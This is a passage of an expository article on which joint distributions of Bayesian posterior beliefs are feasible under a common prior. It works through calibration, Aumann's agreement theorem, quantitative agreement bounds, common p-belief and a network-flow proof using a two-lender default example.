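# Which joint distributions of posterior beliefs are possible under a common prior

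## What is a feasible joint distribution of beliefs, and what decides feasibility for one agent?

When several people share an initial opinion about an uncertain fact and then learn different things, their opinions change differently. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how each person's opinion changes. It also restricts how the revised opinions can vary together, whatever the evidence. For instance, two people who started with the same opinion cannot become certain of opposite answers. Probability theorists and game theorists study which combinations of revised opinions can occur, and how often. The answers are relevant to pooling expert forecasts, designing information for several people, and determining how far rational people can disagree.

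### Two lenders and one company

Suppose that 30 of 100 companies will default on their debts within a year, and that no one can tell at the outset which ones will. Someone draws one company at random. The *state* is high if that company defaults and low if it does not. Two lenders, Ann and Bob, both initially assign probability 0.3 to the high state. This shared probability is the *common prior*, p.

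Ann reads the company's accounts. These contain a warning sign for 24 of the 30 companies that will default and for 16 of the 70 that will not. What she finds is her private signal, and her revised probability of the high state is her *posterior*. Bayes' rule gives it as

posterior after signal s = p·π_high(s) / [p·π_high(s) + (1 − p)·π_low(s)],

where π_high(s) and π_low(s) are the probabilities of the signal in the two states. A warning leaves 24 defaults among 40 companies, so her posterior is 0.6. No warning leaves 6 among 60, so it is 0.1. Before she opens the accounts her posterior is therefore a random quantity, equal to 0.6 with probability 0.4 and to 0.1 with probability 0.6.

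Bob reads the payment records of the same company. The records also carry a warning for 24 of the 30 and 16 of the 70, though not always for the same companies as the accounts.

| | Both see a warning | Only Ann | Only Bob | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posteriors (Ann, Bob) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.1) | |
| Companies that default | 20 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Companies that do not | 4 | 12 | 12 | 42 | 70 |
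| All companies | 24 | 16 | 16 | 44 | 100 |

The bottom row, divided by 100, is the *joint distribution* of the two posteriors, P. Ann's *marginal distribution*, P_1, gives the probability of each of her posteriors. For example, her posterior is 0.6 with probability 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.4. The marginals do not determine P. If Bob had read the accounts instead of the payment records, both marginals would be the same, but P would put probability 0.4 on (0.6, 0.6) and 0.6 on (0.1, 0.1).

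Each lender uses only what he or she has read. When both find a warning, each puts the probability of default at 0.6, although 20 of those 24 companies default and a lender who had read both documents would put it at 0.83. The agents in the model never share their information.

### Feasibility, and what the analyst sees

In general there are n agents, whose signals can be of any kind (a yes or no, a real number, a year of stock quotes) and can depend on one another in any way. An *information structure* is a joint probability distribution over the state and all the agents' signals. Agent i sees her own signal s_i and forms the posterior x_i = Pr(high | s_i), so each information structure produces a joint distribution of x_1, …, x_n. In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) call a distribution P *feasible* for the prior p if some information structure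 with that prior produces it. Probabilists call such a distribution "coherent". Their definition, as in *Coherent distributions* (2024), replaces the signal with a sigma-algebra, the collection of events whose occurrence an agent can determine from her information.

Agents with a common prior agree on more than the prior probability of 0.3. *Contradictory predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) describes a common prior as a shared worldview, in which an expert who knew exactly what the other knows would reach the same conclusions. All disagreement then comes from differences in information, so the model excludes people who weigh the same evidence differently.

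The definition suits an outside analyst who knows the prior and the distribution of posteriors but does not see the signals. In the example, she sees only the bottom row of the table, not the two rows of counts above it. She does not know what Ann and Bob read or how reliable it was, and she has no record of which beliefs went with which state. She wants to know whether Bayesian updating from a common prior could have produced the distribution. One information structure that produces it is enough to show that it could, but to show that it could not, she would have to rule out infinitely many structures, so a test that refers only to P is useful.

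### Where the question came from

Dubins and Pitman (1980) found in *A maximal inequality for skew fields* how large the highest of several agents' posteriors can be on average. According to Burdzy and Pitman (2019) in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, they also showed that any mixture of two feasible distributions is feasible. Gutmann, Kemperman and colleagues (1991) approached the subject through densities with prescribed marginals in *Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, and applied their results to tomography and baseball. In the baseball problem, a batter has a known hit rate against all pitchers, a pitcher has a known rate against all batters, and the problem is to estimate the chance of a hit when the two meet.

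The word "coherent" comes from *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995), which studies a decision maker who consults experts. An expert in their sense shares the decision maker's outlook but knows more, so a decision maker who hears one expert's probability adopts it. Two experts' probabilities are harder to combine because the result depends on how their information overlaps. When both lenders report 0.6, the right conclusion is 0.83, but it would be a different number if the accounts and the payment records overlapped differently. Dawid and colleagues asked which formulas for combining opinions fit which joint distributions of opinions, and they obtained the exact condition for feasibility with two experts. *On the existence of extreme coherent distributions with no atoms* (2023) dates the concept to the 1995 paper, though Dubins and Pitman had worked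 with the same objects fifteen years before that.

Economic theorists seem to have known little of this work until Arieli and colleagues took it up. They connected the two-expert condition to Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents with a common prior cannot agree to disagree, and found a condition for any number of agents.

### Why beliefs must average to the prior

Among all the cases in which an agent's posterior equals x, the state is high with probability exactly x:

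Pr(high | x_i = x) = x.

This is the *calibration identity*, and it holds for every information structure. Suppose first that there are finitely many signals. Several of them may lead to the same posterior x. For each such signal s, the definition of conditional probability gives

Pr(high and s_i = s) = Pr(high | s_i = s) · Pr(s_i = s) = x · Pr(s_i = s).

Summing over all the signals that lead to x gives Pr(high and x_i = x) = x · Pr(x_i = x), and dividing by Pr(x_i = x) gives the identity. With a continuum of signals the law of total expectation does the work of the sum, and for any set A of posteriors

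Pr(high and x_i ∈ A) = ∫_A x dP_i(x).

The identity applies to one agent's posterior at a time. Ann's posterior is 0.6 for 40 companies, and 24 of them default, which matches her posterior. Conditioning on Bob's posterior as well splits the 40 into a group of 24, of which 20 default, and a group of 16, of which 4 default, so neither group's default rate is 0.6.

Calibration here follows from correct updating within the model and does not depend on anyone's track record. Dawid and colleagues distinguish it from calibration in the frequency sense, where, for example, it rains in the long run on 60 per cent of the days for which a weather forecaster announces a probability of 0.6. If each of several forecasters is calibrated in the frequency sense, the long-run joint frequencies of their forecasts and the outcomes satisfy the same identity. The limits on feasible beliefs therefore also apply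 to the forecasters' joint record, even if they never shared a prior.

Now let A be the whole interval from 0 to 1. The left side of the last formula becomes the probability of the high state, which is p, and so

∫ x dP_i(x) = p.

Each agent's posterior must average to the prior. For Ann, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3. This requirement is called the *martingale condition*, after the term in probability theory for a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. *Revealed Information* (2024) uses the term "Bayes plausible", also common, for distributions that satisfy it.

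The condition allows a belief to move any distance but limits how often it can move far. An agent with a prior of 0.3 can reach a posterior of 0.9 or more with probability at most 1/3, because any higher probability would by itself raise her average posterior above 0.3. She reaches this limit if her posterior is always either 0.9 or 0.

### The Splitting Lemma

For a single agent, the martingale condition is also sufficient, so every distribution of posteriors with mean p is feasible. Arieli and colleagues trace this result, the *Splitting Lemma*, to Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and to Aumann and Michael Maschler's 1960s research on the dynamics of arms control negotiations, which appears in Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. The lemma gets its name because information splits the prior into several posteriors whose weighted average equals the prior.

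The proof builds an information structure in which the signal is the posterior itself. Take any distribution P on the interval from 0 to 1 with mean p, where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. The agent will receive a number x as her signal. Draw it from one distribution in the high state and from another in the low state, each obtained by reweighting P:

dP^high(x) = (x/p) dP(x),  dP^low(x) = [(1 − x)/(1 − p)] dP(x).

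So high numbers become more frequent when the state is high and less frequent when it is low. The construction must pass three checks.

1. Both must be probability distributions. The weights are never negative, and the total mass is (1/p) ∫ x dP(x) in the high state and [1/(1 − p)] ∫ (1 − x) dP(x) in the low state. Both equal 1 because P has mean p.
2. The signal must have the distribution P overall. Mixing the two with weights p and 1 − p gives p·(x/p) + (1 − p)·(1 − x)/(1 − p) = x + (1 − x) = 1 times P.
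3. An agent who receives x must end with the posterior x. Bayes' rule divides the weight from the high state, p·(x/p) = x, by the total weight, which is 1.

Only the first check uses the martingale condition. If the prior were 0.3 and posteriors of 0.1 and 0.6 were equally likely, the mean posterior would be 0.35, and the construction would give probabilities in the high state that add up to 7/6 instead of 1.

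Suppose p = 0.3 and the posterior is 0.1 with probability 0.6 and 0.6 with probability 0.4. In the high state, these two posteriors have probabilities 0.6 × 0.1/0.3 = 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6/0.3 = 0.8. In the low state, they have probabilities 0.6 × 0.9/0.7 ≈ 0.771 and 0.4 × 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.229. These match Ann's accounts, which carry a warning for 24 of the 30 companies that default and 16 of the 70 that do not. An analyst who knew only the prior and the distribution of Ann's posterior could therefore work out how reliable the accounts are. By the calibration identity, the probability that the posterior lies in A given the high state must be (1/p) ∫_A x dP(x), so every information structure that produces P has the same two conditional distributions of beliefs.

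For one agent, then, we can work with distributions of posteriors instead of signals without losing generality, and *Revealed Information* treats the two as equivalent. Research on Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender designs what a receiver will learn, relies on this equivalence because it lets the sender choose any distribution with mean p and leave the signals for later. Even with one agent, the problem is harder when there are several sources of information. Arieli and colleagues point to work by Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica on this case, which considers the whole family of belief distributions that arises as the agent consults different subsets of the sources. No simple characterisation of those families exists.

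### Replacing signals by posteriors

Part of the one-agent construction works for any number of agents. In any information structure, we can replace each agent i's signal s_i with the posterior x_i that she would have computed from it. By the calibration identity, Pr(high | x_i) = x_i, so her posterior is still x_i. The joint distribution of x_1, …, x_n is also unchanged, because these are the same random variables as before. The signals can depend on one another in any way, because each agent updates only on her own. Burdzy and Pitman can therefore define coherence without mentioning signals. They call opinions coherent if each equals the conditional probability of one common event given that opinion.

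Replacing a signal with the posterior it produces can discard information. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Bob sees the payment records or learns nothing and stays at 0.3, and Ann's file includes a note with the result. The coin is unrelated to the company, so the note leaves her posterior at 0.6 or 0.1. But it also reveals something about Bob's belief, which she wouldn't learn from her posterior alone. This information matters in games where agents must anticipate each other, but it doesn't affect the distribution of posteriors. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2021) use signals that coincide with posteriors in all the examples in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)*, a short survey of their results.

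The applied paper *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) notes that treating posteriors as the signals is now standard, but keeps explicit signals because the joint distributions it studies are then feasible by construction. A researcher who starts from a joint distribution of posteriors must check that it is feasible.

The replacement makes that check much smaller, because the analyst no longer has to consider every possible set of signals. In the example, she must divide each of the entries 24, 16, 16 and 44 into companies that default and companies that do not. Calibration requires 24 defaults in the two entries where Ann's posterior is 0.6 and 6 in the two where it is 0.1, and the same totals for Bob's posterior. The actual numbers of defaults, 20, 4, 4 and 2, meet these requirements, and so do 22, 2, 2 and 4. Either division gives an information structure that produces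 P. With one agent, each posterior has a single entry, so calibration fixes the number of defaults in it. When there are two agents, each entry counts towards one of Ann's totals and one of Bob's, and no entry can contain more defaults than companies, so there may be no division that meets both agents' totals.

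## Why is the right average not enough once there are two agents?

Suppose now that 50 of the 100 companies will default, so that p = 1/2, and that the lenders' posteriors (Ann, Bob) are (0, 1) for half of the companies and (1, 0) for the other half. Both averages equal 1/2, so each marginal is feasible by itself. For example, a lender who learns whether each company will default has posterior 0 for half of them and 1 for the other half. But the joint distribution is impossible. Among the 50 companies with posteriors (0, 1), calibration requires that none default, because Ann's posterior is 0, and that all 50 default, because Bob's is 1. If both lenders learned which companies will default, the only pairs would be (0, 0) and (1, 1).

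The contradiction can arise even when neither agent is certain. Arieli and colleagues give the case of two agents whose posteriors of 1/5 and 2/5 always occur together. If Ann's posterior is 1/5 for exactly 50 companies and Bob's is 2/5 for exactly the same 50, then 10 of them must default for Ann's posterior to be correct, but 20 must default for Bob's to be. Both averages are right if Ann's posterior is 4/5 and Bob's is 3/5 for the remaining companies, but the first 50 still have only one default rate. Posteriors of 0.39 and 0.40 would be just as impossible if they always occurred together.

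Two agents with a common prior can hold different posteriors when those posteriors refer to different sets of companies. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.3, Ann's posterior was 0.6 and Bob's was 0.1 for 16 companies. Her 0.6 was the default rate in a group of 40, and his 0.1 was the rate in a group of 60 that only partly overlapped with hers.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved the general result behind these examples in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. Something is *common knowledge* between Ann and Bob if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

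Aumann made this precise with partitions. An outcome specifies the state and everything the agents might observe. Each agent's information divides the set of possible outcomes into cells, and the agent learns only which cell contains the actual outcome. An event is *self-evident* if, whenever it occurs, every agent knows that it has occurred. This means that it is a union of Ann's cells and also a union of Bob's cells. An event is common knowledge at an outcome if it contains a self-evident event that includes that outcome.

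This definition yields the endless chain. When a self-evident event E occurs, both agents know E. Since both know E whenever it occurs, anyone who knows E also knows that both know it, and we can repeat the argument indefinitely. Aumann also proved the converse. If we start from Ann's actual cell, add every cell of Bob's that overlaps with it, then every cell of Ann's that overlaps with those, and continue until nothing new appears, we get the smallest self-evident event that includes the actual outcome. An event satisfies the whole chain only if it contains this set.

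The proof of the theorem is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is a and Bob's is b. Then there is a self-evident event E throughout which they have these posteriors. E consists of whole cells of Ann's, and in each of them

Pr(high and cell) = a · Pr(cell).

Adding up the cells gives Pr(high and E) = a · Pr(E). The same sum over Bob's cells gives Pr(high and E) = b · Pr(E), so a = b. Aumann wrote that he published the observation "with some diffidence", because it is mathematically trivial once the framework is in place.

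Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely outcomes, numbered 1 to 4, with the state high at 1 and 4. Ann learns whether the outcome is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. At outcome 1, her posterior is 1/2 and his is 1/3. She knows his because it would be the same at outcome 2, and he knows hers because it is always 1/2. But Bob can't exclude outcome 3, where Ann would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1. The only self-evident event is the set of all four outcomes, and Bob's posterior varies within it, so his posterior is never common knowledge. The example produces the distribution that puts probability 3/4 on (1/2, 1/3) and 1/4 on (1/2, 1), which is therefore feasible even though the agents never agree.

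Aumann's agreement theorem also does not imply that people with a common prior will usually agree before they talk. In another of Aumann's examples, two people initially consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. A head raises a person's probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3, and a tail lowers it to 1/3. The tosses, and therefore the posteriors, differ with probability 1/3. If the two then tell each other their posteriors, each can work out the other's toss, and both return to 1/2.

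Feasibility concerns the posteriors the agents hold before any such conversation. The agreement theorem therefore restricts the joint distribution only where the information structure itself makes the posteriors common knowledge, as it would if one agent held 1/5 exactly when the other held 2/5.

If an analyst found an infeasible distribution among real people, she could conclude that they had not all updated correctly from one prior, but she could not tell what had gone wrong. Aumann discussed a similar ambiguity in the evidence against the economist John Harsanyi's view that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, which might count against this view. He didn't think this was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

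### The version for sets of beliefs

The analyst sees P but not the partitions, so she needs a condition on P itself. Arieli and colleagues obtain one by replacing single posteriors with sets of them. Let A_1 and A_2 be sets of numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose that agent 1's posterior lies in A_1 exactly when agent 2's lies in A_2, apart from cases of probability zero:

Pr(x_1 ∈ A_1 and x_2 ∉ A_2) = Pr(x_1 ∉ A_1 and x_2 ∈ A_2) = 0.

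If P is feasible, then

∫_{A_1} x dP_1(x) = ∫_{A_2} x dP_2(x).

By the calibration identity, the left side is the probability that the state is high and x_1 is in A_1, and the right side is the probability that the state is high and x_2 is in A_2. These are the same event, so the integrals are equal. The probability that x_1 is in A_1 also equals the probability that x_2 is in A_2, and dividing both integrals by it shows that the agents' average beliefs on the event are equal. When each set contains a single posterior, this is Aumann's conclusion.

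Only the averages have to match. For example, Ann's posterior might be 0.4 exactly when Bob's is either 0.1 or 0.7, with his two values equally likely. Their posteriors always differ in these cases, but Bob's average is also 0.4, so the condition holds.

The agents may have more common knowledge from their signals than they would from their posteriors alone, but the analyst can ignore this because replacing the signals with the posteriors leaves P unchanged.

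### A correction to an earlier special case

Dawid and colleagues had already published a special case in 1995, without mentioning Aumann. They observed that it would be paradoxical if one expert's probability were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the other's were always one minus it. Their Theorem 5.2 concerns two experts with cut-offs c_1 and c_2, where one expert's probability is above her cut-off whenever the other's is below his, and vice versa. They introduce the theorem by describing every such distribution as incoherent, meaning infeasible.

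This is too strong, as Burdzy and Pitman pointed out. Suppose the cut-offs are 1/4 for Ann and 3/4 for Bob, and both posteriors are always 1/2. Ann is always above her cut-off and Bob is always below his, yet the distribution is feasible, since it arises when neither of them learns anything. Burdzy and Pitman add the condition that the agent with the higher cut-off must exceed it with positive probability. With these cut-offs, Bob is then sometimes above 3/4. Whenever he is, Ann is below 1/4, so their averages on that event can't be equal.

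Burdzy and Pitman corrected an error in the introductory sentence. Arieli and colleagues describe the error as one in the theorem, but the formal statement of Theorem 5.2 includes the extra condition.

They also proved a more general result. Take two intervals that don't overlap, and suppose that Ann's posterior lies in some subset of one interval exactly when Bob's lies in some subset of the other. If there is a positive probability that both posteriors lie in those subsets, the distribution is infeasible, because the average of numbers from an interval stays within it, so Ann's and Bob's average posteriors in those cases would differ. The result also holds when the agents estimate any quantity with a finite mean instead of the probability of an event.

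In the paradoxical case from 1995, Bob's posterior is always one minus Ann's. Hers is then below 1/2 exactly when his is above 1/2, which a common prior rules out unless both are always 1/2. For a similar reason, two posteriors that vary can't have a correlation of exactly −1. Both have mean p, so one would be above p exactly when the other was below it.

### Infeasible beliefs without common knowledge

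A distribution can satisfy this condition on sets and still be infeasible. Suppose each lender's posterior is either 0.1 or 0.9, and each of the four pairs has probability 1/4. The posteriors are then independent, and both average to 1/2. The table shows the number of companies with each pair and the number of defaults that calibration requires in each row and column.

| | Bob at 0.9 | Bob at 0.1 | Companies | Defaults required |
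|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at 0.9 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 45 |
| Ann at 0.1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| Companies | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| Defaults required | 45 | 5 | | 50 |

Whichever posterior Ann has, both of Bob's remain possible, and vice versa. If posteriors are the only signals, the whole space is the only self-evident event with positive probability. On the whole space, the condition only requires both average posteriors to equal the prior, which they do.

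But no division of the companies into defaults and non-defaults produces both agents' posteriors. Ann's posterior of 0.9 requires 45 defaults in the top row. At most 25 of these can be companies for which Bob's posterior is also 0.9, so at least 20 must be in the column where his posterior is 0.1. But that posterior allows only 5 defaults in the whole column.

Posteriors can be independent and still feasible, for example when they are 0.3 and 0.7. The top row then needs 35 defaults, so at least 10 must be in the column where Bob has the low posterior, and that column allows 15.

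### The quantitative agreement theorem

Arieli and colleagues turned this kind of counting into a general inequality. For any feasible P, and any measurable sets A_1 and A_2 of posteriors,

Pr(x_1 ∈ A_1 and x_2 ∉ A_2) ≥ ∫_{A_1} x dP_1(x) − ∫_{A_2} x dP_2(x).

The same holds with the agents exchanged, which gives a lower bound on the right-hand side:

∫_{A_1} x dP_1(x) − ∫_{A_2} x dP_2(x) ≥ −Pr(x_1 ∉ A_1 and x_2 ∈ A_2).

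The proof of the first inequality has three steps.

1. By the calibration identity, the two integrals are Pr(high and x_1 ∈ A_1) and Pr(high and x_2 ∈ A_2).
2. Divide the event that the state is high and x_1 is in A_1 according to whether x_2 is in A_2. The part with x_2 in A_2 has probability at most Pr(high and x_2 ∈ A_2). Therefore the difference between the integrals is at most Pr(high and x_1 ∈ A_1 and x_2 ∉ A_2).
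3. Removing the requirement that the state be high can only increase this probability, which gives the left side of the inequality.

The proof uses no assumption about how the signals depend on one another. It also works with sets of signals in place of sets of posteriors, which is how Arieli and colleagues first state the theorem.

For the infeasible example, let A_1 = {0.9} and A_2 = {0.1}. Ann's integral is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the right side is 0.40. The left side is the probability that Ann is at 0.9 and Bob is not at 0.1, which is 0.25. This is less than 0.40, so the inequality fails. Checking only A_1 = A_2 = {0.9} would miss the infeasibility, because the inequality would then be 0.25 ≥ 0, which is true. For the lenders with a prior of 0.3, the corresponding sets are {0.6} and {0.1}, and the inequality holds, with 0.24 on the left and 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18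 on the right.

If the two events in the agreement theorem coincide, both bounds are zero and the integrals must be equal. If they nearly coincide, the integrals must be nearly equal. This is easiest to interpret when the two events are equally likely. Dividing the inequality by their probability gives

average of x_1 on A_1 − average of x_2 on A_2 ≤ Pr(x_2 ∉ A_2 | x_1 ∈ A_1).

So the gap between the average beliefs can't exceed the conditional probability that one agent's posterior is outside his set given that the other's is in hers. In the infeasible example, the gap is 0.8 but this probability is 0.5.

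The gap between posteriors of 1/5 and 2/5 also limits how often they can occur together. Suppose that Ann's posterior is 1/5 for 50 companies and Bob's is 2/5 for 50. Because the posteriors differ by 1/5, at least a fifth of Bob's 50 companies must lie outside Ann's group, so the two groups can share at most 40. They can share exactly 40 if the companies that default are 10 of the shared ones and all 10 that are only in Bob's group. Ann's group then has 10 defaults and Bob's has 20, as their posteriors require.

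For two agents, these inequalities are also sufficient for feasibility if they hold for every pair of sets.

### Common p-belief

An older way to weaken common knowledge, introduced by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet in 1989, replaces knowledge with belief of at least some probability. That probability is usually written p, but p already denotes the prior, so we write q. An agent *q-believes* an event if, given her information, she assigns it probability at least q. *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1996) calls an event E *evident q-belief* if every agent q-believes E whenever it occurs. It calls an event C *common q-belief* at an outcome if some evident q-belief event E includes that outcome, and every agent q-believes C whenever E occurs. Setting q = 1 gives common knowledge, apart from events of probability zero.

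One could instead put "q-believes" into the endless chain one agent at a time, so that Ann q-believes C, Ann q-believes that Bob q-believes C, Ann q-believes that Bob q-believes that Ann q-believes C, and so on, with the same chain for Bob. Common q-belief implies this iterated version but not the reverse, because for q below 1 an agent can q-believe each of two events without q-believing that both occur. Morris (1999) compared the possible definitions in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* and examined which is relevant to results on agreeing to disagree.

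Monderer and Samet proved that if the agents' posteriors are common q-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − q). Neeman improved the bound to 1 − q and showed that no smaller bound holds in general. The improvement matters most for weak beliefs, because the older bound rules out nothing when q is 1/2 or less. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) extends the approach to plausibility measures, which generalise probabilities.

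An example with q = 0.9 shows that Neeman's bound can hold with equality. There are eleven equally likely cases, and the state is high in all but the eleventh. Ann learns only whether the case is the eleventh, and Bob learns only whether it is the first. In cases 2 to 10, Ann is certain that the state is high, while Bob's posterior is 0.9. Each then considers ten cases possible and gives cases 2 to 10 a total probability of 0.9, so these posteriors are common 0.9-belief. The two posteriors differ by 0.1, the most the bound allows.

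To prove the bound, suppose it is common q-belief, with q > 0, that Ann's posterior is a and Bob's is b. Let E be the evident q-belief event in the definition, F_A the event that Ann q-believes E, and F_B the event that Bob does. Bob q-believes E whenever it occurs, so E lies inside F_B. Ann therefore assigns F_B probability at least q whenever F_A occurs, so Pr(F_B | F_A) ≥ q. Similarly, Pr(F_A | F_B) ≥ q. Ann's posterior equals a throughout F_A, since otherwise she would know that the posteriors were not a and b, and she could not q-believe that they were. Likewise, Bob's equals b throughout F_B.

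Let m be the probability of the high state given both F_A and F_B. At least a fraction q of F_A lies in the overlap, so a is between qm and qm + (1 − q). The same bounds hold for b, so a and b differ by at most 1 − q.

Arieli and colleagues wrote that they knew of no formal connection between this approach and theirs. There is a simple one in one direction, because the quantitative agreement theorem implies Neeman's bound. Suppose a ≥ b, and apply the theorem to the signals for which F_A and F_B occur. This gives

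a · Pr(F_A) − b · Pr(F_B) ≤ Pr(F_A and not F_B) ≤ (1 − q) · Pr(F_A).

If F_B is no more likely than F_A, dividing by Pr(F_A) gives a − b ≤ 1 − q. If F_B is more likely, applying the same argument to the low state with the agents exchanged gives (1 − b) − (1 − a) ≤ 1 − q, which simplifies to the same bound.

Neeman's bound rules out the independent posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9. When Ann's posterior is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, each assigns probability 1/2 to the other's actual posterior, so the pair of posteriors is common 1/2-belief. The posteriors differ by 0.8, but the bound allows a difference of at most 0.5. Monderer and Samet's bound would not rule them out, because it allows a difference of up to 1.

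But some infeasible distributions satisfy the bound. Suppose half the time Ann's posterior is 0.7 or 0.9 and Bob's is 0.6 or 0.8, with all four pairs equally likely. The other half, hers is 0.1 or 0.3 and his is 0.2 or 0.4, again with equal probabilities. Both posteriors average to 1/2. Each agent always considers two posteriors of the other's equally likely, so no exact pair can be common q-belief for any q above 1/2. At q = 1/2 the bound allows a difference of 0.5, and the posteriors never differ by more than 0.3. But Ann's posterior is 0.7 or 0.9 exactly when Bob's is 0.6 or 0.8. On that event her average is 0.8 and his is 0.7, so the distribution is infeasible.

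## Which inequalities decide feasibility for two agents, and why are they sufficient?

A single pair of sets that violates the quantitative agreement theorem proves that a distribution is infeasible. If no pair of sets violates it, the distribution is feasible. Dawid and colleagues obtained this result in 1995. In the agreement form, a distribution P of two posteriors is feasible for some prior if and only if

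Pr(x_1 ∈ A_1 and x_2 ∉ A_2) ≥ ∫_{A_1} x dP_1(x) − ∫_{A_2} x dP_2(x) ≥ −Pr(x_1 ∉ A_1 and x_2 ∈ A_2)

for all measurable sets A_1 and A_2 of posteriors. The previous section proved that every feasible distribution satisfies these inequalities. The harder half is to show that whenever they all hold, some information structure produces P.

The prior doesn't appear in the theorem because the inequalities determine it. If both sets are [0, 1], the two outer terms are zero, so the two posteriors must have the same mean. By the martingale condition, this mean is the only possible prior, p.

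When the means are equal, the right-hand inequality follows from the left-hand one. Replacing A_1 and A_2 by their complements turns each integral into p minus its old value, which reverses the sign of the difference. The left-hand inequality for the complements is therefore the right-hand inequality for the original sets.

### The same condition as a sum

Dawid and colleagues also wrote the condition in a second form. Let p be the common mean of the two posteriors, and let P(B × C) be the probability that x_1 is in B and x_2 is in C. Then P is feasible if and only if, for all measurable B and C,

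∫_B x dP_1(x) + ∫_C x dP_2(x) ≤ p + P(B × C).

To get this from the agreement form, let A_1 be B and let A_2 be the complement of C. The event that x_2 is outside A_2 is then the event that x_2 is in C, and the integral over A_2 is p minus the integral over C. The left-hand inequality becomes

P(B × C) ≥ ∫_B x dP_1(x) − p + ∫_C x dP_2(x),

and moving p to the other side gives the sum. The same steps in reverse lead back to the agreement form. Arieli and colleagues attribute only the sum to the 1995 paper, but it contains both forms, with the difference first.

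Counting companies helps interpret the sum form. Take the infeasible example with 50 defaults among 100 companies, where each lender's posterior is 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other's. Ann and Bob each have a posterior of 0.9 for 45 of the 50 defaults, so both posteriors must be 0.9 for at least 40 companies. But both are 0.9 for only 25. The left side of the inequality is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90, and the right side is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. The shortfall of 0.15 is the same as in the agreement form.

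Counting the companies that do not default gives no further conditions. It replaces each posterior x by 1 − x and the prior p by 1 − p, but the resulting inequality for B and C is the original inequality for their complements, which is already in the family.

### The beliefs in the high state

The proof of sufficiency starts by reducing the search for an information structure to a search for one distribution Q, which will be the distribution of the two posteriors in the high state. Assume that p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Then P is feasible for the prior p if and only if there is a probability distribution Q on pairs of posteriors such that

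1. Q(A) ≤ P(A)/p for every measurable set A of pairs, and
2. dQ_i(x) = (x/p) dP_i(x) for each agent i.

So Q must never exceed P/p, and its marginals must be those of P reweighted by x/p.

If an information structure produces P, the distribution Q of posteriors given the high state has both properties. P is a mixture of Q, with weight p, and the distribution given the low state, with weight 1 − p, so pQ cannot exceed P. The second property follows from the calibration identity, as it did for one agent.

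Conversely, suppose that some Q has both properties. Define a distribution for the low state by

P^low = (P − pQ)/(1 − p).

The first property ensures that P^low is never negative, and its total mass is (1 − p)/(1 − p) = 1. Suppose we draw a pair of numbers from Q in the high state and from P^low in the low state, and tell each agent only her own number. Across both states, the pairs have distribution P. By Bayes' rule, an agent i who receives x assigns the high state probability p · dQ_i(x)/dP_i(x), which equals x by the second property. *Coherent distributions on the square* (2023) likewise represents a feasible distribution by a pair of measures.

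For the two lenders with a prior of 0.3, Q assigns the four pairs of posteriors probabilities of 20/30, 4/30, 4/30 and 2/30. The upper bounds from P/p are 24/30, 16/30, 16/30 and 44/30. These bounds add up to more than 1 because P/p is not a probability distribution.

With one agent, the only candidate for Q is (x/p)P, which never exceeds P/p because x is at most 1. With two agents, many distributions may have the required marginals, and every one of them may exceed P/p somewhere.

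### Feasibility as a flow problem

Suppose first that each agent has finitely many possible posteriors. Let f(x, y) = p · Q(x, y), the probability that the state is high and the posteriors are x and y. We need to fill in a table with numbers f(x, y), each between 0 and P(x, y), so that the row for Ann's posterior x adds up to x · P_1(x) and the column for Bob's posterior y adds up to y · P_2(y).

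We can picture this as a network of pipes that carry probability from a source to a sink:

- A pipe with capacity x · P_1(x) runs from the source to each of Ann's posteriors x.
- A pipe with capacity P(x, y) runs from each of Ann's posteriors x to each of Bob's posteriors y.
- A pipe with capacity y · P_2(y) runs from each of Bob's posteriors y to the sink.

A flow assigns each pipe an amount no larger than its capacity, and the amount entering each posterior must equal the amount leaving it. The pipes out of the source have a total capacity of p, because Ann's posterior averages to p, and the pipes into the sink have the same total. A flow of size p therefore fills all these outer pipes, so the amounts in the middle pipes have the required row and column sums. Conversely, any table that meets the requirements gives a flow of size p. P is thus feasible exactly when the network can carry a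 flow of size p.

The max-flow min-cut theorem, a standard result about networks, determines whether a flow of size p exists. A *cut* divides the nodes into two sides, with the source on one and the sink on the other. Its capacity is the total capacity of the pipes that lead from the source's side to the sink's side. The theorem states that the largest flow equals the smallest capacity of any cut, so a flow of size p exists exactly when every cut has a capacity of at least p.

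Let A_1 be the set of Ann's posteriors on the source's side of a cut, and A_2 the set of Bob's posteriors on that side. The capacity of the cut has three parts:

- The pipes from the source to Ann's posteriors outside A_1 contribute p − Σ_{x ∈ A_1} x · P_1(x).
- The pipes from A_1 to Bob's posteriors outside A_2 contribute Pr(x_1 ∈ A_1 and x_2 ∉ A_2).
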